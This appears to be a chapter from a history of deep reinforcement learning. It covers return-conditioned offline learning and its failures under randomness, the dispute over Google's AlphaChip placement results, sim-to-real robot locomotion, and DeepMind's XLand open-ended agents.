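A request for a high return works badly when chance affects the outcome. Suppose that a safe action pays 5, while a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Each makes up half of the recording. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the policy that a perfectly trained network would learn for a requested return g:

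π(a | s, g) = π_data(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here π_data is the policy that made the recording. The safe action never gives a reward of 10, so for g = 10 its probability is 0 and the agent always gambles. Its average reward is 1, when it could have had 5. More data would not help, because conditioning on a reward of 10 selects the winning gambles and leaves out the nine in ten that gave nothing. IQL avoids this mistake because its loss for Q averages over the outcomes of each action, so it values the gamble at 1 and the safe action at 5.

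Asking for 5 would solve this problem, though someone would have to know that 5 was the right number. In other cases no request works. Suppose a win is worth 1 and there are two actions. The first wins in 90% of attempts but makes up only 10% of the recording, while the second wins in 10% of attempts and makes up the other 90%. Wins from each action then make up 9% of all episodes, so an agent asked for 1 chooses the two actions equally often and earns 0.5 on average. That is better than the recorded policy, which earns 0.18, but worse than always taking the first action, which earns 0.9. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) studies this kind of conditioning as a step that improves on the recorded policy.

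Brandfonbrener and colleagues also proved how much an agent can lose. Let H be the number of steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, and let ε be the largest chance that any step departs from its usual outcome. Let α be the share of recorded episodes that achieve the requested return. With a suitable request, the agent falls short of the best policy by at most

ε(1/α + 3)H²

If nothing is random, ε is 0, and the loss disappears as long as the request equals the best achievable return and the recording contains episodes that reached it. This helps explain the good results of 2021. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) note in *You Can't Count on Luck* that the Atari games and simulated robots in those tests are deterministic or nearly so, whereas driving and conversation are not.

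Their own method, ESPER, replaces each episode's return with the average for a group of episodes, where the groups reflect the agent's choices but not its luck. To form the groups, ESPER trains one network to predict the next state with the help of the group label, and trains the grouping to make the label useless for that prediction. The label must also help to predict the agent's actions, which prevents all the episodes from ending up in one group. In the example, every gamble is assigned a return of 1, including those that returned 10, and every safe choice is assigned 5. No group has an average of 10, and a request for 5 now produces the safe action.

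Paster and colleagues compared the methods on a gambling task, on Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and on the puzzle game 2048. The highest possible average is 1 in each:

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

CQL solved the gambling task but did worse than Decision Transformer at Connect Four, so learning values does not guarantee a better result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes the original method's weakness as a fundamental limitation that methods based on Bellman's equation do not share.

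### Combining parts of different episodes

Even without randomness, the recording may contain no complete example of good behaviour. Suppose one walk in the column goes from cell 1 down to cell 2, then turns round and leaves at the top. Another starts in cell 2 and goes down to the reward. Q-learning can join the useful halves, because it values the step from cell 1 to cell 2 by the best recorded action from cell 2. Decision Transformer was never trained on a return of 1 from cell 1, so it has to extrapolate when given that target there.

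Researchers call this joining "stitching", and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the inability to do it as the central limitation of Decision Transformer. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that methods conditioned on returns cannot stitch in general, even with infinite data. Waiting for complete good episodes can also be impractical. In one of their examples, the number of episodes needed grows as 10^(H/2), where H is the number of steps, so 20 steps require 10 billion episodes. Value learning needs only examples of the individual steps.

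A user also can't reliably get a higher return than any in the recorded data just by requesting it. Chen and colleagues found that Decision Transformer could sometimes exceed the best recorded return, as in Seaquest. But *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that performance generally rises with the requested return up to about the best return in the data, then drops sharply.

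The AntMaze datasets in D4RL test stitching on a larger scale. A four-legged robot has to cross a maze and receives a reward only at the goal, and the recordings for the larger mazes contain few or no efficient complete routes. These are the average scores that Kostrikov and colleagues reported in 2021:

| Method | Nine walking datasets | Six AntMaze datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 51.9 | 16.7 |
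| Cloning the best 10% | 74.0 | 22.4 |
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 | 18.7 |
| TD3+BC | 75.3 | 27.3 |
| CQL | 77.6 | 50.6 |
| IQL | 76.9 | 63.0 |

The last five methods score within four points of one another at walking, but their scores differ widely in the mazes. Decision Transformer scored zero on the four larger mazes. But the Trajectory Transformer averaged 84.0 on five of the AntMaze datasets when Janner and colleagues used IQL's Q estimates to guide its planning, compared with 63.2 for IQL alone. This suggests that Decision Transformer's difficulty came from relying on recorded returns rather than from its type of network.

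### What 162,864 trained policies showed

All these comparisons used few datasets, and the researchers did not tune every method equally well. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, training 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets over nearly a million hours of GPU time. Half of the datasets involve continuous control, mostly of simulated robots, and half come from Atari games, on which they ran five of the algorithms. They generally tried about 200 combinations of settings for each algorithm on each dataset.

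No algorithm was best everywhere. ACT, an imitation method that predicts several actions at a time, did best overall in continuous control. IQL did best on data from reinforcement learning agents, Decision Transformer on tasks with a simulated robot hand, and BCQ on data from hand-written controllers. On Atari, behaviour cloning trained only on the more successful episodes came first, and ordinary behaviour cloning came second. CQL, the standard baseline in 2021, came third on Atari and last in continuous control.

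On 49 shared datasets, IQL ranked below BCQ with the settings recommended by the original papers but above it after tuning. Results varied more with the choice of settings than with the random seed in 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) had already found that IQL was similarly sensitive. Any one of five changes, such as a different learning rate, lowered its total score by 14% to 17%.

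The choice of datasets also affected which algorithm ranked first. Decision Transformer's main evaluation in continuous control covered 12 datasets. When Omi and colleagues drew random sets of 12 from their 57 datasets, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first in 24% of the draws. By searching through such draws, they could find small benchmarks on which ACT, Decision Transformer or BCQ was clearly ahead.

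The differences of one to three points between the leading methods of 2021 on the walking datasets are therefore too small to rank the methods. The gap in the mazes was much larger, but it depends on the recordings. Omi and colleagues used newer AntMaze data and scaled the scores so that 1 is the average return in the recording. Averaging the middle half of the scores gives 0.56 for Decision Transformer and 0.57 for IQL. ACT reached 0.88 by imitation alone, so these recordings probably contain enough complete routes to make stitching less important. The study did not include the Trajectory Transformer, and it tested a successor of TD3+BC instead of the original. These results do not affect the argument about gambling, which follows from the method's definition rather than from a benchmark.

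Tuning on this scale also requires the interaction that offline learning is supposed to avoid. Omi and colleagues tested each policy for 100 episodes in a simulator, but the owner of a real machine may not be able to test 200 unproven policies. Reusing settings that had worked well on other datasets partly solves this problem. For six of the algorithms, the average on unfamiliar tasks was 0.47 with a standard software library's settings, 0.70 with the reused settings, and 0.93 after full tuning.

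### From Gato to current robots and game players

The idea of treating actions as tokens spread further than the idea of requesting a return. In May 2022, DeepMind introduced Gato, a transformer trained on 604 tasks that could use the same weights to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Gato learned mainly by imitating recordings of skilled agents and took no desired return as input. A demonstration at the start of the sequence could show it which task to perform.

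Many current robot models also learn by imitation, but they start from a network that has already learned from images and text. Omi and colleagues describe one such model, π0, in which a large vision-language model works with a smaller network that produces a short series of actions at once. The smaller network uses flow matching, a technique that gradually turns random numbers into actions and can represent several ways of doing the same task. A related method, Diffusion Policy, was among the weakest in Omi and colleagues' continuous-control tests. They warn against drawing conclusions about models like π0 from this result, because they trained Diffusion Policy from scratch on each dataset.

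The language models that now play NetHack and ARC-AGI-3 either generate their moves as tokens, as Decision Transformer did, or write programs that make the moves. Their goals come from written instructions, whereas Decision Transformer needed a target score.

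## June and July 2021: chip layouts and walking robots

Most of the agents described so far acted only in games or simulators, which was typical of the field. In *Evaluating the progress of Deep Reinforcement Learning in the real world*, Garau-Luis, Crawley and Cameron (2021) reviewed proposed remedies for 17 practical obstacles, such as delayed signals, changing conditions and safety limits. They found that researchers had tested most of the remedies only in simulation and had done too little work on problems that combine several obstacles, as real ones usually do. In *Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, Li (2022) described some commercial uses, including Didi's system for assigning ride orders, but still asked why companies had not adopted reinforcement learning more widely.

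Two results from mid-2021 were applied to real hardware. In June, Google researchers described an agent that arranges the parts of computer chips. In July, another group published a method that let a four-legged robot walk over terrain it had not encountered in training.

### Chip placement as a game

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks. Each block contains up to a few hundred large components called macros, mostly memory, and millions of small logic gates called standard cells. Engineers have to decide where all of these go. Long wires waste power and slow the chip down, and only a limited number of wires can fit through any one area. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) reports that engineers spent months on this task and waited up to 72 hours for design software to evaluate each attempt.

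Mirhoseini and colleagues turned the placement of macros into an episode with one step per macro, starting with the largest. The state describes the components, their connections, the layout so far and the macro to place next. The action is a cell on a grid, typically with about 30 rows and 30 columns, and the program blocks any cell where the macro would not fit. After the last macro, a separate method places the standard cells in clusters. It treats the wires as springs that pull connected parts together. The agent then receives its only reward:

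R = −(wirelength + 0.01 × congestion + 0.01 × density)

The program estimates wirelength by adding, for each set of connected points, the width and height of the smallest rectangle that contains them. Points at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 5) have an estimated wirelength of 3 + 4 = 7, and moving the third point to (2, 3) reduces this to 5. Congestion is the average crowding of wires in the most crowded tenth of the grid.

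This reward is a proxy for the power, speed and area of the finished chip, which are what the engineers care about. Only the design software can measure those, and it is too slow to run on the tens of thousands of examples the agent needs. The agent also gets just one reward, after it places the last macro. *Reinforcement Learning Policy as Macro Regulator Rather than Macro Placer* (2024) argues that this makes learning hard, and proposes an agent that improves an existing layout instead of starting from an empty grid.

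Mirhoseini and colleagues pre-trained the agent so that it would get better with each chip it trained on. They first trained a network to predict the reward for 10,000 placements, then used its early layers in the policy. They trained this policy for 48 hours on 20 blocks of Google's AI chips, called TPUs. On a new block, the policy could produce a layout in less than a second or improve through up to six hours of further training. In one comparison, 12 hours of further training gave better layouts than 24 hours of training from scratch.

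The main test used five other TPU blocks. Google's engineers had already laid these out by hand over several months:

| Block | Worst delay in picoseconds (engineers / agent) | Wire in metres (engineers / agent) | Power in watts (engineers / agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 / 84 | 51.1 / 51.3 | 3.74 / 3.59 |
| 2 | 75 / 59 | 62.9 / 59.1 | 3.56 / 3.13 |
| 3 | 18 / 11 | 20.7 / 20.8 | 1.42 / 1.38 |
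| 4 | 58 / 52 | 29.2 / 28.5 | 2.17 / 2.21 |
| 5 | 107 / 68 | 38.0 / 36.6 | 3.23 / 3.28 |

The agent reduced the worst delay, which is how late the slowest signal arrives, on every block, but the total lateness of all signals rose on three of the five. Wire length and power use were mostly within a few percent of the engineers' results, though the agent's layout for block 2 used 12% less power. The main gain was therefore the speed of producing layouts. RePlAce, an academic placement program, took less than an hour, but Mirhoseini and colleagues judged three of its five layouts unusable.

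### The dispute over the results

Nobody outside Google could repeat this test, because the TPU blocks are secret. The first challenge came from a second group of Google researchers, who compared the agent with a stronger version of simulated annealing. This method from the 1980s starts with any layout and makes random moves and swaps. It keeps changes that improve the score and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. The group reported that annealing did better. Google declined to publish the group's paper, and an internal committee concluded that the experiments did not support the paper's claims.

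In 2023, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, published an outside evaluation for which they had rebuilt missing parts of Google's code. They also found that annealing did better than Google's method, as did human designers and a commercial program. Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, combined the two critical studies and concluded that readers could have no confidence in the Google paper's main claims. He objected, among other things, that the reward does not include timing, so results on five blocks could not establish an improvement in timing, which is noisy.

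A Google employee also alleged fraud. Google fired him, and he sued for wrongful dismissal. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) deny any misconduct and cite a Google investigator's sworn statement that the employee said he had no evidence for his suspicion. They also point out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that he did not disclose in his article that he had co-authored the unpublished Google study.

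*Nature* added a warning to the paper in September 2023 and reviewed it again. Goldie and colleagues report that an editor told them in April 2024 that there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024, the journal removed the warning and published an addendum by the authors. At the same time, Google DeepMind named the agent AlphaChip and announced the release of a pre-trained version in *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*. Markov replied that the addendum left all the major concerns open, because Google still had not released the blocks used for training and testing.

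Goldie and colleagues had more substantial technical objections to the 2023 evaluation. They objected that Cheng and colleagues had not pre-trained the agent, which they compared to testing AlphaGo before it had seen a game of Go. They also objected that the evaluation used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, stopped training too early, and tested on older chip technologies. Goldie and colleagues also described an internal comparison from 2020 in which engineers ranked layouts for 20 TPU blocks without knowing who or what had made them. The agent beat one commercial program by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with ties on the remaining blocks. Licence terms prevented Google from publishing the details.

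### The retest and the position in 2026

Cheng and colleagues then repeated their work with these objections in mind. A journal accepted the result, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in December 2025. They used Google's pre-trained version, 256 collecting processes and twice the recommended number of training iterations, and added designs in 7-nanometre technology. One of these was the only test design that Google has made public:

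| Method | Proxy cost (lower is better) | Estimated wire (metres) | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.761 | 0.94 | 55 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.750 | 0.80 | 11 |
| Commercial program | 0.946 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Human layout | 1.126 | 0.93 | – |

AlphaChip's proxy cost was better than the 0.787 Google had published for this design, so poor training is unlikely to explain its result. Simulated annealing still did slightly better on the objective AlphaChip was trained to optimize, and it needed no GPUs or pre-training.

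Results were more mixed in nine further tests, on three designs in three technologies. Annealing had a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip in six and shorter wires in seven. AlphaChip had the lower total lateness in more than half, and the three tests where it had the lower proxy cost were all on the design with the most standard cells. The commercial program had the shortest wires in eight of the nine. On one design, it used about 3 processor-hours, compared with 896 for annealing and 21,507 for AlphaChip.

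The new tests did not support some of the criticism from 2023. Cheng and colleagues had reported that starting positions supplied by commercial software improved AlphaChip's wirelength by up to 10%, which Markov took as evidence of an undisclosed advantage. In the new tests, the starting positions made little difference, as Goldie and colleagues had maintained. Pre-training also helped on a design with 532 macros, where training from scratch failed completely, but pre-training saved little time on smaller designs.

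The retest also strengthened the criticism that the proxy cost is a poor guide to the finished chip. Cheng and colleagues compared 30 layouts that all had a low proxy cost. The rank correlation between proxy cost and final wirelength was 0.40, so the layout with the lower cost had shorter wires in about 70% of pairs. For the worst delay, the correlation was 0.05, or about 53% of pairs, which is close to chance. Training was also erratic, with total lateness ranging from 60 to 355 nanoseconds across nine runs on one design. The timing gains on Google's five blocks are therefore weak evidence of a better method. Goldie and colleagues answer that machine learning often uses training targets only loosely related to the final goal, and that the weights in the reward need adjusting for each chip technology.

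As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful independent reproduction of the paper's claims in a journal or at a conference. Communications of the ACM asked Google and DeepMind for benchmarks of AlphaChip's performance but did not receive them. Google kept using AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues count 10 AlphaChip layouts in one TPU generation, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that, and the chipmaker MediaTek has adapted the method. Markov suggested that Google might use inferior layouts on unimportant blocks to support its own research. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, given what the chips are worth to the company. The growing use is good evidence that the layouts are fit for production, but not that annealing or a commercial program would have done worse on the same blocks.

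Investors have backed Goldie and Mirhoseini while the question remains open. The company they founded, Ricursive Intelligence, raised 300 million dollars at a valuation of 4 billion, according to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026). It optimises a whole chip at once instead of block by block. Reinforcement learning also became part of ordinary design software. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, the first generation of AI-assisted tools used it to search for better placements and wire routes, while newer ones let AI agents operate the design tools.

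Li notes that reinforcement learning can find the shortest path through a network, but Dijkstra's algorithm does it efficiently when the whole map is known. This helps to explain why the old methods did so well at chip placement, where the components are also known and a program can score any layout quickly, which is all that annealing needs. Reinforcement learning has a clearer advantage when the agent must react to conditions that nobody knows beforehand.

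### Rapid Motor Adaptation

A walking robot can't measure in advance how slippery the next patch of ground will be, and it can't be trained by falling over millions of times. Researchers therefore train the policy in a simulator and copy it to the robot. No simulator matches a real robot exactly, so the policy may come to depend on details that are wrong. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, in which the simulator changes the friction, the weight, the strength of the motors and the terrain from one episode to the next, so that the policy has to work under all of them. But a single way of walking that is safe on both ice and concrete tends to be overcautious on concrete.

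Kumar, Fu, Pathak and Malik (2021), in *RMA: Rapid Motor Adaptation for Legged Robots*, gave the robot a way to work out which conditions it was in. Training has two stages. In the first, the policy receives extra information that only a simulator can provide. One network compresses 17 numbers e, which describe the load, the motors, the friction and the ground, into 8 numbers z. The policy π then chooses target positions for the joints from the robot's present state x, its previous action and z:

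zₜ = μ(eₜ), aₜ = π(xₜ, aₜ₋₁, zₜ)

A real robot has no access to e. In the second stage, another network φ therefore learns to estimate z from the states and actions of the last half second. Training minimises the squared error

‖φ(recent states and actions) − zₜ‖²

This is ordinary supervised learning, since the simulator provides the right answer. The estimate is possible because the same command has different effects under different conditions. For example, if a leg moves less than usual for a given command, the robot may be carrying a load. On the robot, φ updates its estimate ten times a second, and the policy chooses an action a hundred times a second. Both networks stay fixed after training, and the robot has no camera.

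In simulated tests, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of trials, compared with 62.4% for a policy trained with randomisation alone and 76.2% for one given the true conditions. Estimating the conditions therefore gave most of the benefit of knowing them. The real robot, a 12-kilogram Unitree A1, crossed sand, mud and tall grass without a failure. It succeeded in 80% of trials on piles of cement and pebbles and in 70% on steps down a hiking trail, although the simulator had contained no stairs, plants or sinking ground. A 30% failure rate is still too high for a robot that works unsupervised.

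### Thousands of robots on one graphics card

The policy trained on 1.2 billion simulated steps. At 100 steps a second, that is about 139 days of continuous walking, which the simulator completed in roughly one day. Later in the summer, Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues (2021) presented a much faster simulator, *Isaac Gym*. Earlier systems usually calculated the physics on ordinary processors and trained the network on a GPU, so they constantly copied data between the two. Isaac Gym does both on the GPU and simulates thousands of robots side by side, which made training 100 to 1,000 times as fast on some tasks.

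In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller, Reist and Hutter (2021) used PPO to train 4,096 simulated copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Copies that crossed their terrain moved on to a harder one, and copies that made little progress went back to an easier one. The policy learned to walk on flat ground in under 4 minutes and on rough ground in 20. The 20-minute run took 1,500 updates, each using 24 steps from every copy, for a total of 147 million steps, or about 34 days of simulated walking.

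In simulation, the policy climbed 20-centimetre steps almost every time. The real ANYmal also went up and down stairs, but Rudin and colleagues did not report its success rate. Errors in its map of the ground, which it built from laser measurements, made the robot less reliable than in simulation, so they limited its speed to 0.6 metres a second.

None of this made the agents learn from less experience. A method that needs 34 days of practice is impractical on one real robot, which would wear out and need someone to pick it up after every fall. In the simulator, those 34 days take 20 minutes of computing, so sample efficiency hardly matters. Success depends instead on whether the simulator includes everything that will affect the robot. For walking it includes enough, since the ground mostly stays still and errors in friction or weight are easy to cover by randomising those values during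 training.

### Why hands are harder than legs

Handling objects is harder to learn in simulation than walking. Whether a screw enters its hole or a cup slips from a grip depends on small forces at several points of contact, and on the exact shape and softness of both surfaces. Simulators calculate these forces only roughly, and a small error can change the outcome. Each new object also needs its own model and each new task needs its own reward, whereas one walking policy is useful almost everywhere.

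OpenAI had used randomised simulation most extensively in this area. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), its researchers trained a policy to turn the cube with a single robot hand, using about 13,000 years of simulated experience. A separate program worked out the moves. The real hand completed the cube in 60% of attempts when the solution needed 15 turns, but in only 20% with the hardest scrambles.

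In July 2021 it became public that OpenAI had closed its robotics team. The company told VentureBeat that it had made the decision the previous October, and that other approaches, such as learning from human feedback, led to faster progress in its reinforcement learning research. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the team, said the main reason was that robotics had access to too little data, while other fields had a great deal. Simulation had given the team plenty of experience with one cube in one hand, but not with the variety of objects that a useful robot would need to handle.

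Later work on handling objects often went back to training on real robots. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained real robot arms on tasks such as assembling parts, while a person stepped in to correct mistakes. The arms reached nearly perfect success rates after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Training on real robots avoids errors in simulated physics, but each task requires its own training and a person's time.

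### From four legs to two

Researchers continued to train legged robots in simulation. Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, addressed the unreliable maps that had troubled Rudin and colleagues. They trained their policy on deliberately corrupted maps, so it learned to rely on what the robot sensed through its legs when that conflicted with the map. ANYmal then completed an Alpine hike without falling in 78 minutes, compared with the 76 minutes suggested for human hikers.

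Later work turned to humanoid robots. Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning*, used a transformer that reads the robot's recent observations and actions. It can infer the conditions and choose the action at once, whereas Rapid Motor Adaptation used two networks for this. Their full-sized robot walked outdoors for a week of testing without falling. Training times also fell. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) reported in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* that they could train in that time on a single consumer graphics card, even with strong randomisation, by using off-policy methods instead of PPO.

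Researchers also found ways to correct the simulator. In *ASAP*, He, Gao and colleagues (2025) first trained a humanoid's control policy in simulation to copy athletic movements, then collected a small amount of data on how the real robot's movements differed from the simulated ones. They trained a second model to adjust the simulated actions so that the simulator reproduced those differences, and continued training the policy in the corrected simulator.

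Copying people has also reduced the need to design a reward for each skill. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trained one policy to follow 700 hours of recorded human movement, rewarding it for staying close to the recording. The policy controls a humanoid's whole body, but a person or another program has to decide which movement will accomplish a task and supply that movement to the policy.

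## July 2021: training one agent on many games

The walking robots of July 2021 coped with unfamiliar ground because the simulator had varied the ground during training, but their task stayed the same. In the same month, DeepMind published an attempt to vary the task as well. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D playground that generates its own games, and an agent that can play many of these games without having practised them. DQN and AlphaZero had to train from scratch for each new game, whereas the XLand agent is a single network that receives the goal of a new game and starts playing at once. Its results therefore test zero-shot generalisation.

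### Worlds, goals and co-players

An XLand task consists of a world, a goal for each player and a set of co-players. The world is the starting layout of floors at different heights, ramps, movable objects such as purple cubes and yellow spheres, and up to three players. Each player carries one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other removes an object or a player for three seconds, then returns it to where it started. The agent receives a small first-person image and its own goal, but not the other players' goals or its own reward.

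Goals are built from four relations: being near something, being on a floor, seeing something and holding something. Applied to the players, objects and coloured floors, these give 212 basic statements, each of which is true or false at any moment. A test goal offers up to three options, and each option requires up to three statements to be true or false. The reward at each step is 1 if every part of at least one option holds, and 0 otherwise:

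r = max over options (min over the statements in the option)

One goal in the paper has two options. The first is to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere. The second is to be near a yellow sphere and see an opponent who is not holding it. Suppose the agent starts beside the yellow sphere with nothing in its hands:

| What happens | Option 1 | Option 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent is out of sight | min(0, 1) = 0 | min(1, 0, 1) = 0 | 0 |
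| The opponent comes into view | min(0, 1) = 0 | min(1, 1, 1) = 1 | 1 |
| The opponent picks up the yellow sphere | min(0, 1) = 0 | min(1, 1, 0) = 0 | 0 |
| The agent, still close by, picks up a purple sphere | min(1, 1) = 1 | min(1, 1, 0) = 0 | 1 |

An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, so an agent that satisfies its goal for the last 600 steps has a return of 600 before discounting. As the third row shows, the difficulty of a goal depends on the other players' goals. In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is not to be seen. Stooke and colleagues calculate that goals with three options of three statements each allow more than 10³⁷ two-player games, and that a world of 9 by 9 tiles can have more than 10¹⁶ terrains.

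### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

Most of these tasks are useless to a given agent at a given moment. If a task is too hard, every reward is 0 and the agent learns nothing, as in Montezuma's Revenge. If it is too easy, there is nothing left to learn. XLand therefore proposes tasks at random and tests each one before the agent trains on it. The agent plays ten episodes, and so does a control policy that acts at random. With thresholds that the paper gives as examples, the program accepts a task only if it passes three tests:

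1. The agent scores more than 450 in fewer than 10% of its episodes, so it has not already mastered the task.
2. The agent beats random play by more than 2 points in over 90% of episodes, so the task is not beyond it.
3. Random play scores less than 5 on average, so the reward depends on skill.

With only ten episodes, the first test means that the agent never scores above 450, and the second that it beats random play every time. Here is how four imaginary tasks would fare:

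| Random play | Agent's ten scores | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All 0 | Rejected as too hard |
| 0 | Between 20 and 300 | Accepted |
| 0 | Between 300 and 700 | Rejected as too easy |
| 60 | Between 100 and 400 | Rejected because random play does well |

The second test excludes every task on which the agent still earns no reward, so training can progress to hard tasks only because XLand contains many intermediate ones. An agent that can find a sphere in an open room will sometimes find one behind a wall, and practice with walls prepares it to find one on a higher floor.

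Thresholds that help a beginner may hold back a stronger agent, so Stooke and colleagues let the thresholds change too. They used population-based training, in which several agents learn side by side, each with its own thresholds and learning rate. The program periodically compares the agents' scores on a separate set of tasks. If one agent does at least as well as another at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles, and clearly better overall, the program replaces the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and randomly changes some of the copied settings.

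### Five generations of agents

Within each task, the agent learns with V-MPO, an actor-critic method. The agent's network estimates the value of the whole goal and of each option within it. A perfect player could always pursue just one option, so the whole goal can't be worth less than its best option. When the estimate for one option exceeds the estimate for the whole goal, the network switches to that option. In one test, the agent was about to carry a black pyramid to an orange floor when a yellow sphere came into view. Putting the pyramid near the sphere was another option in the goal. The estimated value of that option rose sharply, and the agent took the pyramid to the sphere instead.

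Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents in succession. From the second generation on, new agents spent their first 4 billion steps learning partly from the best agent of the previous generation, a technique called distillation. An extra loss penalises the difference between the old policy and the new one:

(1 − rₜ₋₁) × Σ π_old(a) log[π_old(a) / π_new(a)]

The sum is 0 when the two policies give every action the same probability. The factor in front turns the penalty off when the agent has just received a reward. A new agent therefore learns from the old one how to reach a rewarding situation, but can improve on what the old one did there. The best agent of each generation also joined the pool of co-players, which at first contained only a player that did nothing and one that acted at random.

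The first two generations used a different reward to encourage exploration. Under the ordinary reward, an agent that can't see whether it is being rewarded takes a risk whenever it moves something, because it may destroy a state that was earning points. "Self reward-play" pays for changes instead:

r′ₜ = |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|

If the goal is to have two cubes near each other, the agent earns 1 each time it brings them together or separates them. The discount factor falls to 0 at each change, so the agent learns to make the next change as quickly as possible. It learns to reach rewarding states in many tasks this way, but not to stay in them. Training went back to the ordinary reward for the last three generations.

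### Scores on unfamiliar games

The test set had 11,746 tasks, made by pairing each of 1,678 combinations of a game and a world with each of seven co-players. None of the test worlds appeared in training, and neither did any of the test games, even with their colours swapped. The best possible score varies between tasks and is unknown, so Stooke and colleagues divided the agent's score on each goal by the score of the best mixture of reference agents they had already trained.

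| Agent | Tasks with any reward | Score at 10th percentile | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of generation 2 | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| End of generation 5 | 95% | 82% | 112% |

A 10th percentile of 82% means that the final agent did at least that well in about nine-tenths of the test games.

Stooke and colleagues examined the remaining 5% of tasks and judged them impossible even for a human. Nearly all required the agent to make a co-player hold an object or stand on a particular floor, which the co-player had no reason to do. In one task, a physics error had put the object out of reach.

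The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. In a setup like the third generation's, training without dynamic task generation lowered the 10th-percentile score by about 65%. Replacing population-based training with a fixed set of eight configurations lowered it by about 20%, and replacing the network that values each option with a simpler one lowered it by roughly another 30%. Early in training, after 16 billion steps, an agent trained with the full method earned some reward on 84% of tasks. Without task selection and self reward-play, the agent learned nothing useful. These comparisons are strong evidence that the agent needs games in a suitable order, as well as a huge supply of them.

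As the agents improved, tasks with stronger opponents, more direct competition and fewer options began to pass the three tests, though nobody had specified that order in advance.

### Ramps, cubes and chasms

Randomly generated games are hard to interpret, so Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including capture the flag, king of the hill and a version of rock-paper-scissors with coloured spheres. The final agent earned some reward in 36 of them.

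In the best-known example, a purple pyramid sat on a high floor with no ramp leading up to it, a problem that never arose in the training worlds. The agent looked for a ramp and then began to throw objects around. After about five seconds, a slab landed with one end resting on the upper floor, and the agent froze it in place and climbed up. In another task, it had to place a purple cube near both a black and a yellow cube while keeping those two apart. It rearranged the cubes for most of a minute and stopped when the arrangement was right. Since the agent can't see its reward, it must have recognised the correct arrangement from its visual input. Stooke and colleagues confirmed that they could tell from the network's internal activity whether the agent was in a rewarding state.

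It is less clear that the agent understood what a ramp is for. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) says that such behaviours "often appear to be accidental", although they occur consistently. The paper gives no success rate for building ramps, and it reports that the agent earned no reward on a climbing task with a very similar description. The agent also failed when it needed several ramps. When a wide chasm separated it from an object, it walked into the chasm and was trapped. No training world had contained a place with no way out, so the agent had never needed to learn to avoid irreversible mistakes.

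The agent also failed at a task in which a co-player followed it everywhere and it only had to lead the co-player to a certain floor. To discover this, it would have had to experiment with the co-player's behaviour, but it experimented only with objects.

The agent learned this task with thirty minutes of further training. Stooke and colleagues ran the same test on a selection of the hand-written tasks, giving the agent 100 million extra steps on each. The maximum score is 900, which even a perfect player could not quite reach because it takes time to get to the objects. An agent trained from scratch for 100 million steps averaged 9% of this maximum and scored nothing on most of the tasks. The pre-trained agent averaged 39% without extra training and 77% with it.

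### How general the agent was

The results support the title's description of the agents as "generally capable" only within XLand. A median of 112% means that the agent outperformed the reference agents, but the paper reports no human scores for comparison. Earning "some reward" is also a low bar, because one rewarded step out of 900 is enough.

The test games were new combinations of familiar parts. Every XLand game uses the same physics, controls, kinds of object and four relations, and the agent receives its goal as a coded formula rather than as a sentence. Hide and seek, for example, never occurred in training, but games in which the agent had to see the other player did. Researchers call such a family of related environments a contextual decision process, and the Procgen games are another example. Good results on one family show that the agent had learned to combine familiar goals and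 obstacles in new ways, which earlier agents trained on a single game had no opportunity to do. They do not show that it could play Atari, let alone use a real kitchen.

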